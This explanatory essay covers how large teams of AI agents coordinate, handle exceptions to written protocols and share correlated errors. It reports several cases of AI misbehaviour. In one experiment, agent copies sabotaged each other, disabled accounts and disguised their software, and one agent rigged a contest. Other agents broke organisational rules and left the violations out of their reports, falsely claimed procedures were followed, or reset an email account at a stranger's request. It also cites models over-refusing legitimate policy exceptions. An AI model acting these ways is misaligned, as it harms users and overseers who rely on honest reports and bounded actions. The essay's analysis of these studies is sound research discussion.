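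Hardware also limits the size of a team. When Anthropic ran 100 agents on one shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. For the team of 1,000, it gave each agent its own small virtual machine.

The November team had a considerable head start. It ran on a newer model and received 47 lemmas (supporting theorems) that the August team had already proved. It also received a list of 60 statements to prove (the final theorem and 59 milestones), the definitions they used, and a one-sentence sketch of the proof. The list partly replaced the dependency graph that the August team had needed to work out the major pieces of the proof. The run therefore doesn't show that agents starting from scratch can do without a platform like Prove2Me.

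It also doesn't show how much the other 900 agents added to what 100 could have done. The November team finished about nine times faster, but it needed a third as many tokens and wrote them only about three times as fast. If the August team had 50 members, each November agent wrote about 15% as much per hour as each August agent. Many helpers may have spent much of the run waiting for the lead, for Lean or for a statement to work on. A run with 100 agents, the same model and the same starting material would help settle the question.

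### What the large projects have in common

All of these projects could check the work automatically. Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so an agent can rely on another agent's theorem without reading its proof, and an error can't spread unnoticed from one proof to the next, as it could through a long chain of reports. Carlini put most of his effort into tests for the same reason. Silo-Bench gave its agents no such check. Neither did Anthropic's experiment with fantasy games, since no program can tell whether a game is fun. In the textbook project, the agents had the most trouble with definitions, and Lean could not check whether they had chosen the right ones.

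The projects also had parts that agents could finish separately. Mathematics is unusually suitable for this, because a proof that uses a theorem depends only on the theorem's exact statement. When the work didn't split into separate parts, as with the Linux kernel, extra agents didn't help until someone divided it in a new way.

| Project | Agents | Roles | How agents divided the work |
|---|---|---|---|
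| C compiler | 16 | General programmers and five specialists | Lock files |
| Textbook | 30,000 runs in total | Eight | Assigned proofs and a list of issues |
| Fermat, August | Dozens | Writing, checking and proving statements | Dependency graph |
| Fermat, November | 1,000 | Lead and helpers | The lead's assignments and a database |

By most measures, these protocols are simple. Even the textbook project had fewer roles than a hospital ward, and Gloeckle and colleagues borrowed its procedures from human software teams. None of the projects required precise timing, and a failed proof wasted only tokens and could be retried, unlike a failed landing on an aircraft carrier.

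The number of dependent hand-offs is the exception. The August proof of Fermat's theorem used about 29,500 intermediate theorems, many of which other theorems relied on. But the agents applied the same rule thousands of times, which was to prove a clearly specified statement and make the result available to everyone. A shared record held the proof's complicated structure, and each agent had to understand only a small piece of it.

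The agents worked far faster than people had. Mathematicians led by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began their own formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem in 2024, and the field expected the work to take years. Coordination alone doesn't explain the difference, since the agents also wrote Lean much faster than people do and worked around the clock.

### Speed and difficulty

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) doubts that large swarms will achieve much more than speed. Naam argues that more agents can finish many problems sooner, but that the benefit for solving harder problems shrinks very quickly and may even stop. Unless agents get much better at dividing problems, Naam finds it hard to see even billions of copies of today's models making repeated breakthroughs on the hardest ones. Naam is discussing whether AI can rapidly improve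 itself, and acknowledges that the experimental data are limited.

The controlled experiments are mostly consistent with Naam's argument. Kim and colleagues found that using a team helped little on tasks where a single agent was already fairly successful, and badly hurt performance on tasks whose steps depended on each other. The Fermat runs also fit the argument, because translating a known proof took an enormous amount of skilled work but no new central idea.

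Still, speed and ability are hard to separate on a project of that size. If 50 agents worked for 11 days, one agent would need about a year and a half to do the same work, assuming it never lost track. A team may be the only practical way to finish such a project, even if a single agent could do every part of it. The early attempts also had many agents and failed, so the benefit of adding agents depended on how they shared the state of the work. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that research forecasts need to consider how quickly people get better at using a lot of research effort at once, as well as how quickly the effort grows. Platforms like Prove2Me help teams use more effort at once, so measurements of badly organized teams may underestimate what larger teams can do.

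The most difficult case for Naam is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, says OpenAI used a swarm of about 10,000 agents. The result was new and the problem was very hard, but we can't attribute the success to the size of the swarm without knowing how far the same model gets with ten agents, or with one.

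Anthropic's search for security flaws, described earlier, is a more direct comparison of coordinated and independent agents. Coordination helped the agents choose where to look, but didn't clearly make them better at finding a flaw once they were looking in the right place. This supports Naam's distinction, although choosing where to look is a large part of many hard problems.

Other details fit less well with rapidly diminishing returns. The coordinated agents kept finding flaws at a roughly constant rate throughout the run, while building tools and specializing in particular kinds of flaw. They found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents reported, which suggests that they had found little more than half of the flaws within reach in the core code. The true share may be lower, because both methods probably found the easiest flaws. But the team always had 45 members, so the steady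 rate shows that further work kept turning up flaws, without showing that a larger team would have found more.

The choice of model made a larger difference. A coordinated team running on Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws, while the team running on Mythos Preview found 266.

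## Situations the protocol did not foresee

The Fermat and textbook projects repeated a few kinds of step thousands of times under fixed rules, but storms are less regular. Suppose a levee breaks two days after the insurer's agents start work. The protocol requires them to have every damaged house inspected before they price the repair, but inspectors can't reach half the houses. This is an exception, a situation where the protocol has no rule or its rule gives the wrong action.

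Handling an exception takes four steps. The agents have to notice that the rules no longer fit, and someone with the authority has to decide to depart from them. The agents then have to improvise together, so that one doesn't pay claims based on aerial photographs while another rejects the same kind of claim for lack of an inspection. When the roads reopen, the agents have to return to the rules.

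Small exceptions are common even in routine work. In a work-to-rule dispute, employees pressure their employer by doing exactly what the written rules require. Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, cites such disputes as evidence that following the rules and getting the job done can be incompatible. Aircraft mechanics, for example, may have half an hour to prepare a plane with several faults, and may lack the right tool or part. They improvise, teach each other their methods and keep unofficial notes. Their supervisors see a signed form and conclude that the mechanics followed the procedure.

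An AI agent that receives only a written procedure lacks the unwritten knowledge and habits that staff use to carry it out, and giving the same procedure to 1,000 agents doesn't supply them. *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents* (2026) gives the example of a rule that expenses above $250 need a manager's approval. The rule doesn't explain how to find out who the manager is or which software sends the request, because experienced staff know. The paper concludes that an agent given such a document inevitably fails unless people help to complete the document. That is too strong as a general claim, since Claude 4 Opus completed 72% of the tasks in Amazon's test of expert-written procedures.

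### Noticing that the rules no longer fit

On January 15, 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 flew into a flock of geese shortly after taking off from New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports in *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) that the captain called for the checklist for a failure of both engines 17 seconds after the collision, and that the first officer already had it out.

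Airbus had designed this checklist for failures above 20,000 feet, because its planes spend most of their time at high altitude. Flight 1549 reached only about 3,060 feet, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Airbus SAS A320-214*. The checklist was three pages long, and the crew got through roughly a third of it in the three and a half minutes or so they had. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart the engines, as the checklist required, because he couldn't know how badly the birds had damaged them. The crew never reached the instructions for landing on water, which they needed most.

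The captain departed from the checklist in one important way by starting the auxiliary power unit, a small extra engine that supplies electricity, immediately after the collision. This step comes late in the first part of the checklist, after the attempts to restart the main engines, and the crew would not have reached it by working in order. Starting the unit kept the plane's electronic stall protection working. The captain landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived.

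Recognizing an exception also takes time. In later simulations, pilots who turned toward an airport immediately after the collision landed safely in 8 of 15 attempts. In the one attempt with a 35-second delay for recognizing the problem and choosing a response, the pilot didn't reach the runway.

The NTSB recommended a separate checklist for low altitudes and "gates", which are conditions that make a crew reconsider whether it is on the right page of a checklist. A gate might send pilots straight to the landing steps if they are below 3,000 feet. The insurer could put gates into its harness. If more than 5% of the addresses inspectors try in an hour are unreachable, the software could stop scheduling visits and alert a supervisor. A gate works only for a quantity that somebody thought to measure, but its designers don't have to foresee the cause. The same gate would work whether the cause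 was a broken levee, a fuel shortage or a wrong map.

AI agents often notice that something is wrong without working out what it is. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary computer tasks, then changed something that a successful solution had relied on. For example, they might block writing to a folder where agents would normally save their results. The tasks remained solvable, but nobody told the agents about the change. On one set of 140 tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84% to 53%. The two models below noticed the change almost equally often, but differed greatly in what they did next.

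| | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the original tasks | 97.0% | 71.9% |
| Recognized the change | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Worked out its cause | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the approach | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| Success on the changed tasks | 74.5% | 35.5% |

The comparison favors GPT-5.5 because Singh and colleagues designed the changes around its solutions, kept only changes that it sometimes overcame, and had it judge how far each attempt got. Still, weaker models more often repeated an approach that had already failed.

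When the instructions disclosed the change, the models recovered an average of 72% of the success they had lost. So in a team, only one copy has to discover a change, such as a closed folder or a flooded road, and post a notice for the others. Unlike people, copies can check for notices before every action without getting tired of it.

Changes partway through a task are harder to handle because a single failure may be temporary. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) gives agents tools that change during a session and sometimes fail temporarily, so the agents have to distinguish a temporary fault from a new rule. A team that rewrote its plan after every network timeout would do as badly as one that never rewrote it. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) changes hidden rules during a task. Although the changes were simple, current agents remained weak at both exploring their surroundings and revising their conclusions.

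### Deciding who may depart from them

Dekker describes two opposite errors. First, people can keep following a rule that no longer fits. In the Mann Gulch fire of 1949, the firefighters who died were those who kept carrying their tools, as their organization required, while the fire gained on them. Second, people can depart from a rule that still fits, or depart from a rule without knowing enough to do so safely. Investigators can later blame them for inflexibility in the first case and for a violation in the second.

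Swissair Flight 111 shows how hard it can be to decide at the time whether to follow a protocol or depart from it. In 1998, its pilots noticed smoke while flying off the coast of Nova Scotia. The co-pilot wanted to descend quickly and suggested dumping fuel early to make the plane light enough to land. The captain told him not to descend too fast and insisted on working through the checklists. According to the NTSB, the checklist they were using would have taken 20 to 30 minutes, but the plane crashed about 20 minutes after the crew detected the fire, killing all 229 people on board. Dekker stresses that the pilots didn't know how serious the fire was, or whether they could skip steps and still land.

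A short calculation shows why making people more obedient doesn't solve the problem. Let p be the probability that a rule no longer fits. Following it anyway then costs F, while departing from a rule that does fit costs D. Departing is the better choice if p·F is greater than (1 − p)·D, which means that

p > D/(F + D).

If F is $10,000 and D is $30,000, an agent should depart once it is 75% sure that the rule no longer fits. If the organization punishes departures so heavily that the agent treats D as $90,000, it will wait until it is 90% sure. Dekker likewise argues that people under pressure to comply demand more evidence before they adapt, and that gathering it takes time. Giving people more freedom without more skill has the opposite effect. Dekker therefore recommends training people to judge when and how to depart from a procedure, but admits that nobody is sure how to do this well.

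*Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) found that AI models overwhelmingly refused to make exceptions to a policy, even where people would have made them. If a customer's hospital stay made a claim a day late, such a model might still reject it. Training the models on people's decisions and the reasons for them brought the models closer to human judgment, including on kinds of cases that weren't in the training examples.

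In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), Lee, Hwang and colleagues found agents breaking rules that the user had no authority to lift. They tested 12 open models on 97 scenarios in simulated organizations, such as a retailer and a hospital system, where the agent could finish its task only by breaking such a rule. For example, a payment might need a second signature while everyone who could sign was away. The correct response was to do the permitted part, stop and report. In some runs, the harness also included an instruction to finish the job and sent the agent back to work when it stopped.

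| Share of runs in which agents broke the rule | User stated the rule | Rule was in an internal document |
|---|---|---|
| No pressure to finish | 4.7% | 32.2% |
| Pressure to finish | 8.5% | 43.6% |

When the agents were under pressure to finish, 98% of their violations of written rules came after the rule had appeared on their screen. In 89% of a sample of these runs, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. It usually went ahead for the sake of the user's goal.

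Agents most often broke rules by misusing an official exception. Many of the simulated tools had an emergency option for cases when the normal procedure was blocked, and the documents stated when agents could use it. Agents used it when those conditions weren't met. Each exception the insurer writes into its protocol could therefore become another way around the rules, unless the harness checks that the conditions are met.

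Under pressure to finish, GLM 5.3 broke 1% of the written rules and gpt-oss-120b broke 90%. Lee and colleagues tested no closed models, so the averages don't describe the strongest systems. Their scenarios also cover only one of Dekker's errors. None of them rewards an agent for breaking a written rule, so an agent that kept following a rule after it stopped making sense, like the firefighters who held on to their tools at Mann Gulch, could get a perfect score.

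An agent that asks for permission may still ask the wrong person. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead a group of agents. One researcher told an agent a secret by email and then asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it proposed resetting its whole email account. It asked the researcher to confirm, although the researcher wasn't its owner, and then went ahead. The reset removed the owner's email setup but left the message on the provider's server, and the agent wrongly reported that the secret was gone. Shapira and colleagues conclude that such agents often don't know the limits of their abilities, and so fail to hand decisions over to their owners. The researchers were looking for weaknesses, so the study doesn't measure how often they occur.

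### More exceptions than a supervisor can handle

The simplest rule about authority is to refer every exception to a supervisor. The organization theorist Jay Galbraith explained in the 1970s why this works only up to a point. Rules let people coordinate without talking to each other, and managers decide the cases the rules don't cover. As work becomes less predictable, more of these cases arise, until managers receive them faster than they can decide them.

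Suppose that a team settles 600 claims an hour and that its supervisor can decide 12 exceptions an hour. If exceptions arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time from referral to decision, in hours, as

1/(12 − λ),

where λ is the number of exceptions per hour.

| Claims that are exceptions | Exceptions per hour | Average time to a decision |
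|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 10 minutes |
| 1.8% | 10.8 | 50 minutes |
| 1.9% | 11.4 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 2% or more | 12 or more | Keeps growing |

A supervisor who seems to have plenty of spare time at 1% is overwhelmed at 2%. A disaster can cause that increase within an hour, when decisions are most urgent.

Galbraith listed several remedies. An organization can allow itself more time or spare staff, or give each group everything it needs to finish its own work. It can also invest in better information systems, or let people in different departments settle matters directly instead of going through their managers.

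One of these remedies, adding supervisors, is much easier with copies, because the insurer can start ten more within minutes. This helps when the exceptions are independent of each other. But if they all concern the last three available inspectors, ten supervisors deciding separately may promise the same inspector to ten houses, so the supervisors need a protocol of their own.

Extra copies don't help when only a person may approve a departure from the protocol. If the insurer refers 1% of its 10 million yearly claims to people, and each referral takes ten minutes, the decisions take about 16,700 hours a year, the working time of eight or nine employees. At 10%, the insurer needs more than 80 employees. At $50 an hour, referring even 1% of claims costs over $800,000 a year, four times as much as having the copies read the whole protocol from the cache once per claim.

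### Improvising together

The Flight 1549 pilots had no suitable procedure for their situation, but their standard division of labor was still useful. The captain flew the plane, talked to air traffic control and looked for a place to land, while the first officer worked through the checklist. They had no time to discuss every decision, so each watched and listened to the other. The NTSB credits their coordination, which US Airways had made part of all its training, with improving everyone's chances of survival.

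The Incident Command System applies this idea to whole organizations. Emergency services use it for fires, floods and other events that nobody can plan in detail. It defines five functions (command, operations, planning, logistics and finance) but prescribes little about how to fight a particular fire. As Vendrell explains in an article for security officers, one person can perform all five functions in a small incident, while a large one may need a full staff for each. The organization can therefore grow without anyone inventing a new structure.

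*The Incident Command System* (Bigley and Roberts, 2001) is a study of how a fire department used that system. Bigley and Roberts found that this very bureaucratic system produced remarkably flexible organizations, and they attributed the flexibility to three things: commanders could quickly change the structure by adding units or reassigning roles as the fire developed, crews could improvise within limits set by their superiors, and everyone worked to keep a shared picture of the situation. Their findings weaken the view that more formal rules always make an organization more rigid. However, they based their explanation on observations of a single department, so they didn't measure how much better the system works than an alternative.

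The system is also less effective when several organizations each have their own command. According to *Naturalistic observations of multiteam interaction networks* (2023), communication and coordination failed among four separate command structures after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, which probably increased damage and deaths. In a disaster of that size, no agency has authority over all the others.

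Anthropic gave three copies of one model incompatible orders. Each copy had its own virtual machine and was told to rewrite the same program on a shared server, but in a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others, and they had no rule for resolving conflicts. Anthropic ran this test 120 times with each model, watching the copies for four hours each time.

The copies quickly assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them, when there had only been a mix-up. All the models began to sabotage the other agents' work and protect their own. They disabled each other's accounts, disguised their own software as something harmless or as another agent's, and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' processes.

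Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds: one agent won by force, by locking the others out; all but one gave up; all the agents agreed on a truce; or they never settled the conflict. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models were over within two hours.

The figure for Mythos 5 describes only how the runs ended. In some of them, one agent locked the others out, then restored their access and agreed to a truce. Anthropic warns that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly, and concludes that skill at a task doesn't guarantee cooperation. On a server that customers were using, an hour of sabotage could do serious harm even if the agents apologized afterward.

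Some of the truces again raised the question of authority, because the agents found a workable way to settle the conflict but nobody had given them the right to decide it. In many peaceful endings, the agents explained their orders to each other, removed their harmful code and asked a person to decide. In several runs with Mythos 5, however, they held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favor Rust. It won, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions.

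These results also show that shared weights don't guarantee cooperation. The three copies had the same training and dispositions, but different orders were enough to make them work against each other. Anthropic didn't test a version with a rule for conflicts, so the experiment doesn't show how much one would have helped. The rule could have been a single sentence telling agents to stop and ask for instructions if they found someone else changing the same program. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that some models would carry on despite this rule, so a lock in the harness that let only one agent change the server would be safer.

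### Returning to the rules

After the landing on the Hudson, the first officer of Flight 1549 began the evacuation checklist, which fit the new situation. The captain considered doing his part, judged that the items wouldn't help, and ordered the evacuation directly.

Organizations find it harder to return to the rules after a departure from them has worked well. Dekker explains that designers often write rules for the worst case, so in ordinary conditions staff can skip a step without harm. Each success makes the shortcut seem normal, and the next departure is again only a small one. Newcomers eventually learn the shortcut as the way to do the job. When an accident follows, managers often add more rules. After the 1994 helicopter shootdown over Iraq, US headquarters in Europe sent out new rules in documents several inches thick. Dekker doubts that more rules prevent the next accident, because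 they don't address why people departed from the old ones.

Copies have an advantage here, because a temporary departure from the protocol ends with the session if the next one starts from the original protocol. They lose this advantage if they save what they have learned. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied could edit their own operating instructions, and a workaround stored there would apply to every later session. If many copies share one file of notes, a shortcut can spread through the organization in minutes instead of years. The insurer could give each temporary rule an expiry date, after which the harness deletes it unless a supervisor renews it.

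Returning to the rules also requires an honest record of the departure, and agents' own reports are a poor source. Lee and colleagues found that agents often left their violations out of their final reports. In *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a test of agents that work under long policy documents, Gemini 3.5 Flash requested an insurer's approval for a treatment without opening the patient's laboratory results, then reported that it had strictly followed the standard operating procedure. Other agents ran a required check and then acted against its result. A supervisor who read only such reports would see no exception, much like the aircraft mechanics' supervisors with their signed forms. The insurer therefore has to check the reports against the harness's log.

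### Whether more rules help

A longer protocol has more places where it can fail. Suppose that each rule independently has a 1% chance of going out of date during a year. The chance that at least one of k rules does so is

1 − 0.99ᵏ,

which is 18% for 20 rules and 87% for 200. Rules can also conflict with each other. A set of 200 rules contains 19,900 pairs, far more than anyone is likely to check by hand. And since every copy receives the same protocol, every copy has the same gaps.

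Copies can use exception rules that no person would memorize. Flight 1549's first officer found the right page quickly partly because he had just finished his training. His handbook listed only six emergencies that needed special treatment. If the correct response depended on ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the plane is below 3,000 feet, has fuel or is over water, there would be 1,024 possible combinations. No crew could learn a separate checklist for each, but software could instantly select the right one, and a copy would have to read only that checklist.

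Copying a model removes the limit that memory puts on a protocol's length, but someone still has to think of the ten conditions and write and test those 1,024 pages. Airbus had no low-altitude checklist because it hadn't considered developing one, not because pilots couldn't have remembered it. The NTSB found that such checklists weren't readily available in the industry.

Strong models may handle unforeseen cases by reasoning about what a rule is for. If an agent knows that the insurer requires inspections to prevent fraud and pricing errors, it can propose aerial photographs when the roads are flooded. The success of training on people's explanations suggests that reasons carry over to new situations better than instructions alone. The truces among copies of Mythos 5 also suggest that the strongest models can work out how they should respond to a conflict, at least eventually.

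General reasoning can also lead an agent away from a rule that exists for a specific reason. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models as co-pilots in simulated emergencies on two small aircraft, with no handbook and only their own knowledge of aviation to rely on. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, handled 73% of the attempts completely and safely, but succeeded in all three attempts on only 53% of the tasks. In some failures, several models gave the same plausible reason for an action that the aircraft's handbook contradicts. Having the handbook might have prevented many of these mistakes. The test shows what agents lose when they have to reason without written rules, but it doesn't measure how well they would judge when to depart from such rules.

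The insurer's protocol could give the reason for each important rule, so that agents can recognize when it no longer applies. It could also include rules like those of the Incident Command System, which don't depend on the cause of the emergency. For example, the rules could say that any agent that can't safely apply a rule must report this, and that the harness then makes one agent the coordinator for that district. The coordinator may postpone inspections but may not approve payments above a set limit, and a named person decides everything else. These rules would work for a broken levee and for an event that nobody at the insurer has imagined.

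## Shared flaws and the revision of a protocol

Suppose the insurer runs 1,000 agents and a different person wrote each agent's instructions. If each set of instructions independently has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, about 10 agents will be flawed. If all 1,000 agents instead share one protocol with the same 1% chance of a serious flaw, there is a 99% chance that none of them is flawed and a 1% chance that all of them are.

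| | Separate instructions | One shared protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of flawed agents | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3 | 99 |
| Chance that no agent is flawed | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that more than 100 are flawed | Practically zero | 1% |

The spread matters when a large failure does disproportionate harm. Supervisors could redo the work of 10 flawed agents, but if all 1,000 overpaid at once, the insurer might run out of cash before anyone noticed.

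Sharing a protocol also allows more thorough testing, which this calculation leaves out. If the insurer has 10,000 hours for testing, it can spend all of them on a shared protocol, but only 10 on each of 1,000 separate sets of instructions. If the extra testing cuts the chance of a flaw from 1% to 0.1%, the expected number of flawed agents falls from 10 to 1. When testers find a flaw in the shared protocol, one correction repairs every agent.

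Most organizations fall between these extremes, because even people who work separately make some of the same mistakes. Correlation measures this on a scale where 0 means that errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always occur together. If each of N agents is flawed with probability p, and the correlation between any two is ρ, the standard deviation is

√(N·p·(1 − p)·(1 + (N − 1)·ρ)).

For the 1,000 agents, a correlation of only 0.01 raises it from 3 to 10, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to 32.

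### Programs that failed together

Engineers have long hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately. All the versions run side by side, and the majority decides the output. This method, called N-version programming, works best if the versions fail on different inputs.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. The researchers accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran a million more tests on all 27 and compared the results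 with those of an older, thoroughly tested program.

Of the 27 versions, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, and on two of these, eight failed at once. If the versions had failed independently, each at its own rate, two or more would have failed together on only about 127 tests.

About half of the faults affected more than one version. Four programmers, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles gives the same result as comparing the angles. That is true in exact arithmetic, but a computer's rounding can make it false. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' knowledge rather than the specification. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made mistakes that others made.

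The result shows that a calculation based on independence can greatly overestimate the reliability of N-version programming. As Knight and Leveson pointed out, it doesn't show that the method is useless. The experiment also covered only one short program. The question it raised has become practical again because AI has lowered the cost of writing many versions of a program, and *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) reports that people have started experimenting with this.

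### How similar the errors of language models are

Copies of one AI model have much more in common than students at two universities. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how much this matters with questions that each had one right and one wrong answer. Errors by copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.40 for different models. A standard formula converts such a correlation into the number of independent agents that a group of N is worth:

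N / (1 + (N − 1)·ρ).

At a correlation of 0.68, ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents. Adding more hardly helps, since even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1/0.68, or about 1.5. In practice, a market in which copies bet on the answers was no more accurate with 40 copies than with 5.

These were small models, and the questions came from a test of common misconceptions, which may have raised the correlations. But other tasks have produced even higher ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had models make rough numerical estimates. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from three companies and cites a typical range for human forecasters. Applied to groups of ten, the formula gives these results:

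| Group of ten | Error correlation | Independent agents it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Human forecasters | 0.1 to 0.3 | 2.7 to 5.3 |
| Different models, two-answer questions | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| Copies of one model, two-answer questions | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Different models, rough estimates | 0.59 | 1.6 |
| Copies of one model, rough estimates | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Different companies' models, forecasts | 0.77 | 1.3 |

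Some of this similarity arises because some questions are hard for every model. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tried to separate difficulty from other causes. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. Together, the models were worth about two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case, and difficulty explained only a small part of the gap.

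Better models may still share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models both missed a question on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random errors would have matched 33% of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them, though a more accurate model also makes fewer errors.

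Correlated errors weaken two common safeguards, voting and checking. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

As for checking, suppose that two agents each wrongly accept a share of false insurance claims, p₁ and p₂, and that their errors have a correlation of ρ. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share that gets past both:

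p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two checkers each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, 1% of false claims get past both. At the correlation that Begin and colleagues found for copies of one model, 7.1% get past both. Replacing one copy with a different model that has the same error rate, and whose errors have a correlation of 0.40 with the first model's, would reduce this to 4.6%. But if the second model accepted 25% of false claims, at the same correlation, 7.7% would get past both, so the insurer would do better with another copy of the first.

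Gorbett and colleagues also found that changing the model may not help much in practice. In one comparison, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the models' judgments, that share rose slightly. If the protocol itself contains a wrong rule, a second model that follows the rule will approve the mistake, however different its training.

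### One faulty file on 8.5 million machines

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its customers' Windows computers and crashed them. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million machines. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of the affected machines belonged to organizations that run critical services.

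CrowdStrike's sensor is a program installed on each computer that looks for signs of an attack by comparing the computer's activity with patterns in files the company sends out. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a new kind of pattern had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values. The earliest patterns accepted anything in the last field, so the sensor never had to read the missing value. On July 19, a new pattern required something specific in that field, so the sensor tried to read the missing value and Windows crashed.

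A checking program had approved the file because both relied on the mistaken assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values. Two copies of a model can similarly misread a rule in the same way.

According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released new versions of its sensor in stages, starting with its own computers, and let customers stay one or two versions behind. It released pattern files, which change more often, without these precautions.

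The company withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but this didn't fix the computers that had already crashed. Ten days later, it reported that about 99% of sensors were back online. It then began releasing pattern files in stages, starting with a small test group called a canary, and added a waiting period at each stage.

A flawed protocol for AI agents would probably do less uniform damage than this file did, since copies read different cases and act partly at random. But it would be harder to notice than a crashed computer, because an agent that applies a wrong rule can keep settling claims and writing letters as usual.

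### How to revise a protocol

Suppose the insurer's protocol tells copies to reject any roof claim without a photograph taken before the storm. The rule excludes many honest customers, even though it seems sensible.

The insurer first has to detect the fault. It can look for an unusual number of appeals, or have people review a random sample of decisions. Agreement among copies isn't a reliable sign that a decision was right. Gorbett and colleagues suggest a partial check that doesn't require knowing the right answer. The insurer could ask each of two models, in separate questions, whether the policy covers a claim and whether it excludes the claim. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error. The check misses cases in which both models give answers that are consistent but wrong. In tests, it revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in models' written answers,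 after the researchers corrected for a tendency to say yes.

Once the insurer suspects a rule, it can test whether that rule is to blame by running the same claim a hundred times with the rule and a hundred times without it, starting each copy fresh. This is easier with copies than with a human claims handler, who would remember the case from one run to the next.

The next step is to test a new version on past claims. If a version makes no mistakes on n representative claims, the insurer can be 95% confident that the version's error rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out an error rate of one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 claims without a mistake. But if the old rule rejected customers who had no photographs, and nobody inspected their roofs, past claims don't show which of those customers were honest.

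The insurer can then release the new version in stages. It settles about 27,400 claims a day. Suppose that the new version still mishandles one claim in 1,000:

| Share of claims under the new version | Claims in one day | Expected errors | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 274 | 0.3 | 24% |
| 10% | 2,740 | 2.7 | 94% |
| 100% | 27,400 | 27 | Practically 100% |

A day at 1% protects the insurer against an error that affects most claims, but would probably miss this one. Waiting longer at each stage catches more errors but delays the revision's benefits. Even a long trial won't test a rule for broken levees unless a levee breaks.

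During a staged release, copies with different versions of the protocol may have to work together. If an inspection copy writes its report in a new format, a pricing copy with the old protocol may misread it. The insurer can avoid this by teaching every copy to read both formats before any copy writes in the new one. Rules for dividing work are harder to mix. If one version assigns streets by copy number and another by postal code, two copies may take the same street while another street gets nobody. The insurer should change such rules for a whole district at once and let each claim finish under the version it started with.

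If the trial goes badly, the insurer can restore the old file. New sessions will use it immediately, but sessions already running still contain the new text, so the harness has to restart or correct them. Notes that agents saved under the faulty rule also need correcting. The insurer can't recall letters that customers have read, and may struggle to recover money it has paid. The insurer settles about 1,500 claims in 78 minutes, the time CrowdStrike needed to withdraw its file.

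### Fast installation and slow discovery

Retraining people takes much longer than replacing a file. Training each of the human insurer's 10,000 employees for an hour on a revised protocol would cost $500,000 at $50 an hour, and scheduling the sessions may take weeks. Some employees will still fall back into old habits. Storing the revised protocol for the copies costs about $1.60 at the cache prices used earlier, and every new session can follow it within seconds. The copies' advantage is smaller if the change is simple enough to explain to employees in a memo, or if a developer has trained the old rule into the model's weights.

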